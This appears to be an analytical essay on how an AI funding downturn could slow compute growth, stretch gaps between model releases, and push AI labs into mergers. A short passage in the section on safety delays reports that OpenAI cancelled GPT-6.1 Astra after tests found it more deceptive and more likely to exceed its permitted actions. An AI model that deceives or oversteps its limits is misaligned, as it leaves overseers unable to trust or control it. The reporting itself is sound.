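Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks Anthropic's acceleration rules out the view that additional labor achieves almost nothing without more chips. He still thinks compute could plausibly become the limit later, and notes that some algorithms may work only at larger scales. If Tadepalli is right, even Davidson's first conclusion is less secure, because Anthropic's researchers may have had more chips as well. METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's assessment.

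AI models that do research also still have poor judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. A lab with plenty of compute can make up for this by trying many ideas and keeping the few that work, but a lab with little compute has to choose well which ideas to try, and AI helps least with that choice. So AI labor probably reduces the effect of a compute shortage but doesn't eliminate it.

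### Longer lead times

Compute growth could also slow without a crash. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that bigger projects take longer to build, and that investors want to see the results of one before they pay for the next.

| What a lab has to do | Rough investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
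| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Expand a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI had around $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have reached a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expected it around 2035. The delay is five years, even though the growth amounts to less than two tenfold increases, because the lead times add up over successive rounds of building.

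This is fairly mild by Whitfill's formula. Spending would grow about 1.5-fold a year to reach a trillion dollars in 2035, and chips would also get cheaper, so compute would grow about two thirds as fast as before. Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect could be smaller, since a determined company can build quickly. Elon Musk's xAI finished its Colossus data center in 122 days. OpenAI's compute budget has grown faster than 2.2-fold since then, so long lead times haven't held it back yet.

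In a crash, long lead times would delay the slowdown in compute growth, because data centers that companies had already paid for would keep opening for a year or two after investors stopped funding new ones.

### When funding stops growing

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) describes a much harsher slowdown. The raw computing speed of the largest training systems grew about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year, between the system used for GPT-4 in 2022 and those planned for 2026. Most of this growth came from higher spending, and the rest from compute getting about 1.4 times cheaper each year. If the trend continued, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers $140 billion borderline plausible and $770 billion out of reach unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success.

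If spending then stopped growing, compute would grow only as chips got cheaper, by 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would have grown 2,000-fold in the six years to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. In the discussion below the post, Nesov moved this to 2045, after allowing for budgets that grow about 10% a year. He imagines an uneven path, with "wailing and gnashing of teeth in the early 2030s" and then faster growth from a lower level. If Nvidia had to accept lower profits, the one-time drop in chip prices would shorten the 22 years from 2028 to 2050 by less than three.

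Training text would also run short. Nesov estimates that a model trained on a $140 billion system might need 1,400 trillion tokens, while the largest datasets companies had disclosed held about 40 trillion. Labs can repeat their data, but the model learns less from each repetition.

Nesov's scenario depends on AI failing to become much more useful by about 2030, and he didn't particularly expect that. He worried that reinforcement learning might only bring out abilities a model already had from pretraining. Progress since then, much of it from reinforcement learning in coding and mathematics, makes this look less likely.

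Whitfill's formula puts these estimates on the same scale. The last column shows how long AI would take to progress from work-week tasks to work-month tasks.

| Scenario | Compute growth rate compared with before | Doubling time, now 3.6 months | Work week to work month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 100% | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| Epoch AI's longer lead times | 67% | 5.4 months | 11 months |
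| Growth rate halves | 50% | 7.2 months | 15 months |
| Nesov, budgets grow 10% a year | 35% | 10.4 months | 21 months |
| Nesov, budgets stay flat | 27% | 13.6 months | 28 months |

These delays are probably too long, because the formula leaves out what AI researchers contribute. But even in the last row, AI improves at about half the pace of METR's original seven-month trend, and people considered that trend very fast at the time.

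### A delay of months or of years

Some people who take the risk of a crash seriously expect it to have at most a modest effect on when dangerously capable AI arrives. Others find this hard to believe, since the labs rely on huge sums for data centers and skilled staff. Growth in compute and progress in algorithms depend on exponential growth in investment, which a crash would end. On this view, a crash would slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet.

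The two sides disagree partly because they have different crashes in mind. On the modest side, a comment in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* projects that models in 2031 could use 200 to 400 times as much compute as the models in use when it was written, and that a bursting bubble might cut this by up to a factor of three. By Whitfill's formula, cutting research compute to a third would make time horizons about 2.6 times shorter, a delay of 5 months at the current pace or 10 months at the original one. Nesov's scenario of flat budgets slows progress far more because compute growth stays slow year after year. A crash that interrupts funding for a year or two would probably look more like the first case.

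Forecasters also disagree about how soon dangerous AI would arrive without a crash. If AI could automate most AI research by the end of 2027, as some extrapolations from METR's findings suggest, a crash in 2027 would come too late to change much, because the labs would already have most of the chips they needed. If that level of automation would otherwise take until 2035, the effects of slower compute growth would accumulate over eight years.

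Algorithmic progress would also take time to slow. One commenter on Nesov's post guessed, with low confidence, that if labs stopped adding compute and staff, it would take two or three years to fall to half its rate, partly because labs would learn to use what they had more efficiently. But under Whitfill's equation, if compute were frozen, β were 1 and algorithms were initially improving 3.5-fold a year, the rate would halve in under ten months. For that to take two or three years, β would have to be around 0.3 or 0.4, meaning that ideas get harder to find more slowly.

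Governments might replace some of the lost money. The US or Chinese government could pay for a large AI project, which would shorten the delay for whichever labs it chose. Nobody can put a good probability on this, but it is one reason a crash could affect the technology less than the companies.

Forecasts of AI progress after a crash would also depend on its cause. If investors left because AI had stopped getting more useful, forecasters would have reason to expect slower progress even before the money ran out. If they left because of interest rates or an accounting scandal, forecasters would need to account only for the lost funding. This autumn's evidence points away from a technical failure, since time horizons kept doubling while OpenAI's revenue was flat.

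## Why the gaps between model releases might lengthen

A lab with less money would probably pretrain new models less often, but its customers might not notice for a year or more. Labs can cheaply release improved versions of existing models, and a lab that is losing customers has good reason to do so quickly. A long gap between releases is therefore weak evidence that a lab is short of money.

### Flagships and base models

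A release gap is the time between two comparable model releases by one lab. Customers mostly care about flagships, the best general-purpose models a lab sells. New base models, the models pretraining produces before any post-training, affect the lab's budget more. A new flagship can be an old base model with more post-training, so the gaps between flagships can be short even when the gaps between base models are long.

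Version numbers don't reliably show which releases have a new base model. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 had OpenAI's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 didn't have one, although its number suggests a bigger change. In 2026 OpenAI introduced a naming system in which the number gives a model's generation and a name such as Sol, Terra or Luna gives its tier, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release*. Customers can't tell from either part whether the base model is new.

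Release dates are a little uncertain too, because labs often release a model in stages. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to a limited group about two weeks before the general release. It released GPT-6 Astra to selected organizations on September 3 and to ordinary subscribers over the following days. Most gaps could be wrong by a few days, and the gaps before and after GPT-5.6 could be wrong by about two weeks.

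### OpenAI's releases since 2023

OpenAI has had the clearest trouble raising money this autumn, so its release record is a useful test. Most of the dates below come from endoflife.date, a community-run site that tracks software launches and retirements. The site leaves out GPT-4.5, which was only a preview for developers but was available to ChatGPT subscribers from February 27, 2025.

| Flagship | Released | Days since the last one | New base model? |
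|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | – | Yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 6, 2023 | 237 | Unclear |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 189 | Yes |
| o1 | December 5, 2024 | 206 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | 84 | Yes |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | 48 | No |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 113 | Probably not |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12, 2025 | 97 | Probably not |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 29 | Probably not |
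| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 84 | Probably not |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 49 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 | 77 | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | 56 | Probably |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | 75 | Unclear |

The gaps between OpenAI's flagship releases have shortened since 2023. The first three gaps averaged 211 days, and the seven since GPT-5 averaged 67 days. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) said in April that AI releases were getting faster, which was right, at least compared with 2024. But OpenAI's gaps have stayed close to ten weeks on average since December 2025, so the shortening seems to have stopped.

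Choosing the flagships takes some judgement. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, as a step towards a general-purpose agent. Counting it as a flagship would split an 84-day gap into gaps of 56 and 28 days and lower the average since GPT-5 to 58 days.

The gaps between OpenAI's base models don't show a steady trend. They were about 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, nearly 10 months to GPT-4.5, 14 months to GPT-5.5, and just over 4 months to GPT-6 Astra. The last gap is the least certain because it assumes that Astra has a new base model. That is likely, since OpenAI credits Astra partly to advances in pretraining, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it came from the company's largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips.

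The best evidence that a lab can release new flagships without new base models comes from the 14 months between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released five flagships in that time, apparently without fully retraining a base model, though it may have done smaller or partial pretraining runs. Money was plentiful at the time, but if a downturn had stopped OpenAI from pretraining a large model during those months, customers might have seen much the same series of releases.

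### Fewer runs or smaller ones

A simple formula gives the time between large training runs:

years between runs = cost of one run ÷ yearly budget for such runs

Suppose a lab has $6 billion a year for flagship training runs that cost $3 billion each. It can start one every 6 months. If its budget halves, it has to start runs less often or make them smaller.

| Yearly budget | Cost of each run | Time between runs |
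|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | $3 billion | 6 months |
| $3 billion | $1.5 billion | 6 months |
| $3 billion | $3 billion | 12 months |
| $3 billion | $6 billion | 24 months |

The lab would wait 24 months for a $6 billion run only if it expected a lot from the run. By the formula in the previous section, doubling training compute with the same algorithms makes the tasks a model can complete only about 37% longer. A lab that spent an extra year saving for that would probably lose customers to rivals. Computing would get cheaper during the wait, but it would get cheaper for every rival too.

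Gaps can also lengthen while the budget is still growing. Labs have usually made each generation of models much larger than the last. If every run costs a fixed multiple of the one before, and the budget grows at a steady rate, the gap settles at:

years between runs = log(cost of a run ÷ cost of the previous run) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of the budget)

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that investment in the largest training run had grown about threefold a year. At that rate, a lab could triple the cost of its runs every 12 months. If its budget only doubled each year, tripling the cost would take 19 months, and at 1.5-fold growth it would take 33. With a flat budget, each gap would be three times as long as the one before. Even a slowdown in funding growth could therefore lengthen the gaps between generations considerably, unless labs accepted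 smaller increases in training spending from one generation to the next.

A lab short of chips could also train for longer. Epoch AI used 100 days as the typical length of a frontier run in 2025, and estimated that developers would never want to train for more than about nine months. A lab with half the chips could do the same training in 200 days. Its next model would come 100 days late, but later gaps would return to normal if every later run also took 200 days and the lab started runs as often as before.

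### Parallel projects and the life of a model

To start training runs as often as before, a lab would need several projects going at once, which it might not be able to afford if it is short of money. A lab with two teams that each take a year to produce a flagship can release one every six months by staggering them. If it merges the teams to save money and the work doesn't go any faster, the gap doubles to a year. OpenAI had two lines of models in early 2025. It released GPT-4.5 between the reasoning models o1 and o3, which came out 132 days apart, so customers got three flagships in that time instead of two.

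A lab might also want to use each model for longer to recover its cost. Suppose a $3 billion model adds $500 million a month to gross profit, compared with continuing to sell the old one. The lab recovers the cost in six months. If customers are spending less and the model adds only $250 million a month, that takes a year. The next training run is then harder to justify to investors, since it would also take longer to pay off. The lab still shouldn't hold back a better model that is already finished, because it has already spent the money on the old one.

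Individual model versions can be short-lived. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, four months after releasing it. OpenAI says in its *Model Release Notes* that it retires little-used models so that it can serve its newest ones better. A lab can earn money from a base model for much longer than from any one version, because each update built on it gives the lab something new to sell.

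### Competition and cheap updates

Losing business can make a lab release models faster. OpenAI's shortest gap between models was the 29 days before GPT-5.2, which it released after declaring a "code red" over Google's Gemini, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. The Next Web describes OpenAI as still under the code red in April 2026, when it was losing ground to Anthropic with business customers. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that month, 49 days after GPT-5.4 and a week after Anthropic's latest model.

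OpenAI may well respond to this autumn's flat revenue in the same way. A funding downturn could then lead to fewer base models but more frequent updates. If rivals were also short of money, though, OpenAI would face less pressure to hurry.

Updates can cost very little. OpenAI's release notes for 2026 include changes to a model's tone and to how long it thinks before answering. In January the company made GPT-5.2 more conversational by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message, which requires no training. Such changes are not flagship releases, but a lab that wanted to appear active could group several of them under a new version number.

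A lab can also get several releases from one large model by training smaller, cheaper models to imitate it. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22 and, a week later, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertises as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price. OpenAI may not have made these models by imitation, but they add releases in the same way. From January to November 2026, OpenAI added about 20 text models to its service for developers. Only five of them were flagships, and perhaps two had new base models.

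### Projecting model counts from investment

Epoch AI's 2025 report is one of the few attempts to connect investment with the number of models. It counts notable models, meaning ones that are highly cited, widely used, state of the art or otherwise historically important. Versions that share a base model count once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which DeepSeek post-trained from V3, are one model. The method has four steps:

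1. Estimate the compute of the largest training run each year by multiplying the investment in its hardware, the computing speed each dollar buys, and the length of the run.
2. Spread the year's other models below that maximum, following the pattern of 2010 to 2024, and adjust for how many models are expected to use at least a tenth of the largest run's compute.
3. Estimate how many notable models there will be in total.
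4. Draw that many models at random from the distribution and count those above a threshold, such as 10^26 operations.

Epoch AI ran this for three scenarios.

| In 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models that year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run that year | 3 | 11 | 56 |
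| All models so far above 10^26 operations | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints, companies finish the data centers they are already building, and investment levels off. Only one or two developers keep spending at that level. Three large models a year would mean one every 4 months from a single developer, or one every 8 months from each of two. Both gaps are shorter than OpenAI's average of about 10 months between base models since 2023. So in this scenario, the main change is that fewer labs make large models, and the remaining labs don't have to release them less often.

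However, the projection is a poor guide to a real funding cut. Even $30 billion was about three times the cost of the largest clusters under construction in 2025, so the scenario describes slower growth rather than a cut. Epoch AI also set the number of models separately from investment, and the conservative scenario has fewer models only because Epoch AI assumed so. Lower investment makes each model smaller but doesn't change how many there are. Epoch AI acknowledges that it didn't model how investment affects the other inputs.

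This also explains why the count of models above 10^26 operations wasn't very sensitive to investment. By 2030 that threshold is far behind the frontier, and even a lab with fairly little money can pass it. The effect of investment is much clearer at a threshold of 10^28. The first model to pass it arrives in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median one and 2029 in the conservative one.

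*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) also projects how training compute will be spread across models and counts those above each threshold. It relies mainly on the same Epoch AI dataset, so agreement between the two forecasts would be weaker support than agreement between independent sources.

### Delays from safety tests and government review

OpenAI slowed its work in August 2026 for reasons unrelated to funding. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models the company was preparing to release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It had just had a security incident involving its models and the AI platform Hugging Face, and early tests suggested that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

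In early September, Constellation Research judged in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace. Later that month, Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company was releasing models at "breakneck speed". OpenAI may have been slower than its rivals, but the 56-day gap before GPT-6 Astra was shorter than the company's own recent average, despite the pause.

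After the pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, which it had planned for October. The model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do. Gangwar reports that OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

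OpenAI went 75 days between releases. If it had released GPT-6.1 Astra in mid-October instead of cancelling it, the gaps would have been about 42 and 33 days. The long gap is weak evidence of a shortage of money, even though investors were hesitating over OpenAI's funding round during those weeks. A lab that needed revenue would have had a strong reason to release a finished model. OpenAI also released GPT-6.1 Sol within a day or so of cancelling Astra, so it hadn't stopped releasing models.

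Delays can also cause money trouble. In August, press coverage quoted in *GPT 6*, a page that collects news about the model, warned that even a short disruption at OpenAI could affect revenue expectations. If weak sales followed a long gap between releases, the gap would look like a result of the funding problem it had helped cause.

Safety requirements are likely to keep taking time and compute. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the inference it covers, including the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning. If half the cost of a $3 billion run were spent on such inference, monitoring would add $300 million. The lab with $6 billion a year could then start a run every 6.6 months instead of every 6. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before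 continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

The US government can delay releases too. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Lawfare also reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

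A 30-day review, nearly half of OpenAI's usual gap between releases, would lengthen only the first gap after the rule takes effect. Every later model would also be delayed by a month, so the time between them would stay the same. Reviews of unpredictable length would be more disruptive. If one model passed in a week and its successor took two months, the gap between them would be seven or eight weeks longer than the lab had planned.

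## Mergers and acquisitions among AI labs

A lab that can't raise money may sell itself or merge before its cash runs out. In a downturn, this would probably happen mostly to small and mid-sized labs. OpenAI and Anthropic are now so valuable that almost nobody could buy either one whole, and falling share prices would also weaken potential buyers.

Consolidation reduces the number of independent labs through mergers, acquisitions or deals with the same effect. Some of these deals leave much more of a lab intact than others.

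| Form | What the buyer gets | What is left of the lab | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full purchase | The whole company, including its debts and contracts | Whatever the buyer decides to keep | SpaceX and Cursor, 2026 |
| Absorption into a richer parent | The same, often from an owner the two companies share | A lab that trains models with its parent's money | SpaceX and xAI, 2026 |
| Merger of two weaker labs | Both sides' customers and staff | One research program, usually, where there were two | Cohere and Aleph Alpha, 2026 |
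| Licence-and-hire deal | The right to use the technology, and the key staff | A company with its old models but few of the people who built them | Microsoft and Inflection, 2024 |
| Sale of data centers or contracts | Computing capacity | The models and staff, with less compute | No clear case, though SpaceX leases chips to Anthropic |

### Licence-and-hire deals

Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 at a valuation of about $4 billion. It had very little revenue. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its roughly 70 employees to run a new consumer AI division. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models. That was about a sixth of Inflection's valuation and half of what it had raised the year before.

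Inflection had released a new model less than two weeks before its March 2024 deal with Microsoft. Later that year its new chief executive said it would no longer compete to build the next generation of models, so the company survived, but not as a frontier lab. Microsoft's new AI division did not release a large model of its own until August 2025.

Nvidia considered a similar deal this autumn with Reflection AI, a US lab that two former Google DeepMind researchers founded in 2024 and in which Nvidia had already invested $800 million. According to Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, the Financial Times reported in October that the companies were in early talks about a purchase, a larger stake, more chips, or a deal in which Nvidia would hire the staff and license the technology. Reflection had released its first model, Beam, only days earlier,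 and in April it had been seeking funding at a valuation of $25 billion (Kitson, 2026, *Nvidia may be negotiating the full acquisition of start-up Reflection AI*).

Reflection released Beam with open weights, so anyone can download it. The Trump administration hopes Reflection will compete with cheap Chinese open-weight models. If Nvidia hired Reflection's staff, people could still use Beam, but nobody would be obliged to build a successor.

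### xAI and Cursor

SpaceX bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, in February 2026. xAI's shareholders received SpaceX shares worth $250 billion, and SpaceX itself was valued at $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). This gave them a fifth of the combined company.

Musk said SpaceX acquired xAI because data centers on Earth can't meet AI's demand for electricity and SpaceX could put data centers in orbit (Engadget's *Elon Musk's SpaceX has acquired his AI company, xAI*). The Decoder wrote that economics probably mattered just as much, and the accounts in SpaceX's share-sale prospectus (*S-1/A*) support this. The AI division, which includes the social network X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, it had an operating loss of $2.5 billion and capital spending of $7.7 billion.

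SpaceX's connectivity business, mainly the satellite internet service Starlink, made $4.4 billion in 2025, which wasn't enough to cover the AI division's losses. The combined company's cash fell from $24.7 billion to $15.9 billion in the first three months of 2026, and Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* puts its debt at $29.1 billion. *xAI Blasts Off*, an analysis of the deal, predicted that xAI would benefit from both SpaceX's revenue and SpaceX's value as a public company. The value as a public company turned out to matter much more, since SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. A parent in the same position during a downturn might not have been able to sell shares.

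The lab has kept releasing models under its new owner. Musk said in March that its model, Grok, had to be rebuilt from the ground up, and in late May he announced that a new base model had finished training (PCWPlus, *Névleg is összeolvadt a SpaceX és az xAi*). The lab changed its name to SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*) and released Grok 4.6 in August.

By then SpaceX had made a second purchase, Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool and trains some models of its own. In April SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares, and in June, days after listing on the stock market, it signed a binding deal (Dina (2026), in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). SpaceX wanted Cursor's data on how programmers work, which it could use to train Grok, and Cursor wanted compute. Cursor didn't appear to be in financial trouble,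 since investors had raised its valuation from $2.6 billion to $29.3 billion during 2025.

If SpaceX had not used its option to buy Cursor, it would have owed Cursor $10 billion in fees, payable in cash once SpaceX was listed. That was nearly two thirds of the cash SpaceX held at the end of March. Buying Cursor with shares took no cash for the purchase price, so a company short of cash had a good reason to make the bigger deal.

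Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that the purchase was complete. It described Grok 4.6, released two days earlier, as an early look at what the two companies could build together. Neither deal is a good guide to how a forced sale would go, because both took place while investors were eager to buy SpaceX shares.

### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Toronto-based Cohere and Heidelberg-based Aleph Alpha signed a merger agreement in September. Both sell AI to businesses and governments, and they say customers increasingly want systems that they can run on their own computers and that meet local rules. The combined company will reportedly be worth $20 billion, compared with $7 billion for Cohere alone a year earlier (Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*).

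Cohere and Aleph Alpha have tiny revenues by the standards of frontier labs. Cohere's revenue was $240 million in 2025, according to Deutscher, though CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026) gives the same figure as this year's annualized revenue. Anthropic took in that much every 1.3 days in the third quarter. Aleph Alpha earned less than €1 million in 2023 and has since moved from frontier models to software that helps customers use AI.

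Merging two labs that both need money doesn't raise any, so outside investors have to supply it. In Cohere's merger, the German retailer Schwarz Group plans to invest €500 million and provide computing capacity from its cloud business. A group backed by the Canadian government may add $3 billion. Together, the two investments would equal about 7% of what OpenAI has committed to spending on compute this year. The merged company could be a solid business but probably not a frontier lab. As of September, regulators had not yet approved the merger, so it's too early to judge its effect on Cohere's models.

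### Selling compute alone

A rival may want a lab's chips more than its models. Transformer suggests that companies with enough money to survive a crash could buy compute for a small fraction of its original price.

SpaceX's lease of about 325,000 Nvidia chips to Anthropic shows how this might work, although SpaceX got a good price. The rent, before the cost of running the chips, is more than twice the 2025 operating loss of SpaceX's AI division. SpaceX also kept its lab and can take the chips back.

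Most labs couldn't do the same because they rent their data centers. They could only transfer their contracts, and the data center's owner would usually have to agree.

### Who could buy in a downturn

The largest labs cost far more than any company has in cash. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia had a combined $400 billion or so in cash and short-term investments in autumn 2025, and have since promised enormous sums to data centers. At the start of December, OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was worth around $2.2 trillion. Microsoft already owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, but buying the rest at a $1.25 trillion valuation would cost more than $900 billion.

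A buyer would also take on the lab's compute contracts, which are very large in Anthropic's case. A hyperscaler with its own data centers might not want those contracts, especially in a downturn, when it could rent or build the same capacity for less.

Buyers can pay in shares instead of cash, as SpaceX did twice. The cost is then the part of the combined company that the buyer's shareholders give up:

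share given up = price ÷ (buyer's value + price)

| What happens | Buyer's value | Price of the lab | Share given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $1,000 billion | $250 billion | 20% |
| Only the buyer falls by half | $500 billion | $250 billion | 33% |
| Both fall by half | $500 billion | $125 billion | 20% |
| The buyer falls by a fifth, the lab by half | $800 billion | $125 billion | 14% |

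A crash makes labs cheaper for a buyer paying in shares only if those shares fall less than the lab's value. SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares, with the number of shares depending on their price. At its June offer price of $135, SpaceX would have had to issue about 444 million. The share price then rose by more than 56% within days (TechSpot's *SpaceX acquires AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion, days after record* (2026)), which cut the number to about 285 million. If the price had halved instead, SpaceX would have needed to issue 889 million.

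The autumn sell-off lowered the share prices of most possible buyers, making it harder for them to buy labs with stock. Anthropic's shares closed at a record on December 4, while Nvidia's and Microsoft's fell. Owners of private labs may also hold out for the old valuation, so for a while buyers could face the same asking prices with less valuable shares.

For smaller labs there are several plausible buyers:

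- **The hyperscalers.** They could afford any lab worth $20 billion or so, probably even during an AI bust.
- **Nvidia.** It agreed in September to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. But its accounting troubles would probably make it hard to pay with new shares for now.
- **SpaceX.** Musk holds about 84% of its votes, so he can issue a lot of shares without losing control. By late November SpaceX was negotiating a merger with Tesla that would create a company worth over $3 trillion (Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap*), which may leave little time for other deals.
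- **Sovereign funds.** These invest a state's money. Saudi Arabia's has around $900 billion, but most of it is already invested. Norway's has about $2 trillion and may not own more than 10% of a listed company's voting shares. They are more likely to rescue a lab by buying a minority stake than to take it over, and a foreign takeover of a US frontier lab would face a national security review.
- **Anthropic.** It has enough cash after its share sale to buy several small labs. But it also needs that cash for its compute contracts, so it would have to want them badly.

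### Merger review in the United States

US law bans acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department of most deals above roughly $130 million, and then usually wait 30 days. If the agencies ask for more information, the review can take most of a year, and a lab with 12 months of cash might run out before it ends.

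Licence-and-hire deals appeal to buyers in large part because a non-exclusive licence and job offers generally don't require notifying antitrust agencies, so the staff can start work within days. The agencies can still challenge such a deal afterwards. Constantin reports that the Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured a deal with Groq, a young chip company, to avoid review. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired two of its top executives. It has defended the deal as an example of the American system working as intended. If the government wins, buyers will have less reason to choose this form.

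A buyer can also argue that the lab would have disappeared anyway, which is known as the failing-firm defence. The agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines set three conditions:

1. The company would be unable to pay what it owes in the near future.
2. It couldn't successfully reorganize in bankruptcy.
3. It has tried in good faith, without success, to find another buyer that would keep its assets in the market and do less harm to competition.

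OpenAI has far too much cash to meet the first condition today. The other conditions would be hard to meet even for a lab that was nearly out of money. US bankruptcy law lets a company drop contracts it can no longer afford, so a lab with good revenue but compute contracts it can't afford might reorganize successfully. The guidelines also count any offer from another buyer above liquidation value as a reasonable alternative. A lab that rents its chips has few assets to liquidate, so a fairly low bid from a small company could block a sale to Google or Microsoft.

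The defence would work best for a small lab with weak revenue and only one bidder. But selling a small lab is the least likely to harm competition, so the buyer might not need the defence. It would matter most if several labs failed at once and the only companies with enough money to buy them were the ones regulators least wanted to see grow.

### Review in Europe and the UK

Regulators in Europe and the UK have treated a licence-and-hire deal as a merger. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft had in effect acquired part of Inflection's business, because the team and its know-how had moved together. It cleared the deal because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to affect competition much. A regulator could use the same reasoning to object if a buyer hired most of a stronger lab's staff.

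The European Commission also considered the Inflection deal a merger but couldn't review it. The EU's merger rules apply automatically only to companies with large sales, and a young lab may have almost none. Seven member states had asked the Commission to review the deal anyway. That same month, the EU's highest court ruled that countries can't refer deals they have no power to review themselves, and the seven withdrew their requests. Some countries, including Italy, have since used national powers to call in small deals and refer them to the Commission, so a buyer can't be sure of escaping review.

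### Breaking up cross-shareholdings before a bust

Large technology companies already own parts of AI labs they have not acquired. In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The investors received a share of revenue or profits and some rights to be consulted or to exercise control. The labs had to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud service, and some agreements gave the investor confidential information about the lab's technology and business. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for labs to change suppliers and for rivals to get compute and talent. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

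In *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, the economist Sharma (2026) wants regulators to use that report to make companies unwind these holdings. He argues that the holdings tie labs to companies the labs might otherwise displace, and would allow one company's failure to spread to the others. The holdings also inflate profits. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and Alphabet recorded about $28.7 billion of similar gains, although neither company had sold the shares.

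Sharma's legal argument relies on the part of the 2023 guidelines that covers minority stakes. His best evidence is an internal Microsoft message that came out in a trial between Musk and OpenAI. Microsoft's chief technology officer had doubts about OpenAI's early research, but he wanted to invest partly because he feared that OpenAI would leave Microsoft's cloud for Amazon's. The message is fairly good evidence that the investment was meant to protect Microsoft's cloud business, but weaker evidence that the stake would spread a crash.

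Contracts are probably a more dangerous link between these companies than shareholdings. If Microsoft were forced to sell its shares in OpenAI, CoreWeave and Oracle would still depend on OpenAI's payments. Amazon wouldn't lose any cash if it had to reverse its accounting gain, but a data center owner whose tenant stops paying may be unable to repay its lenders.

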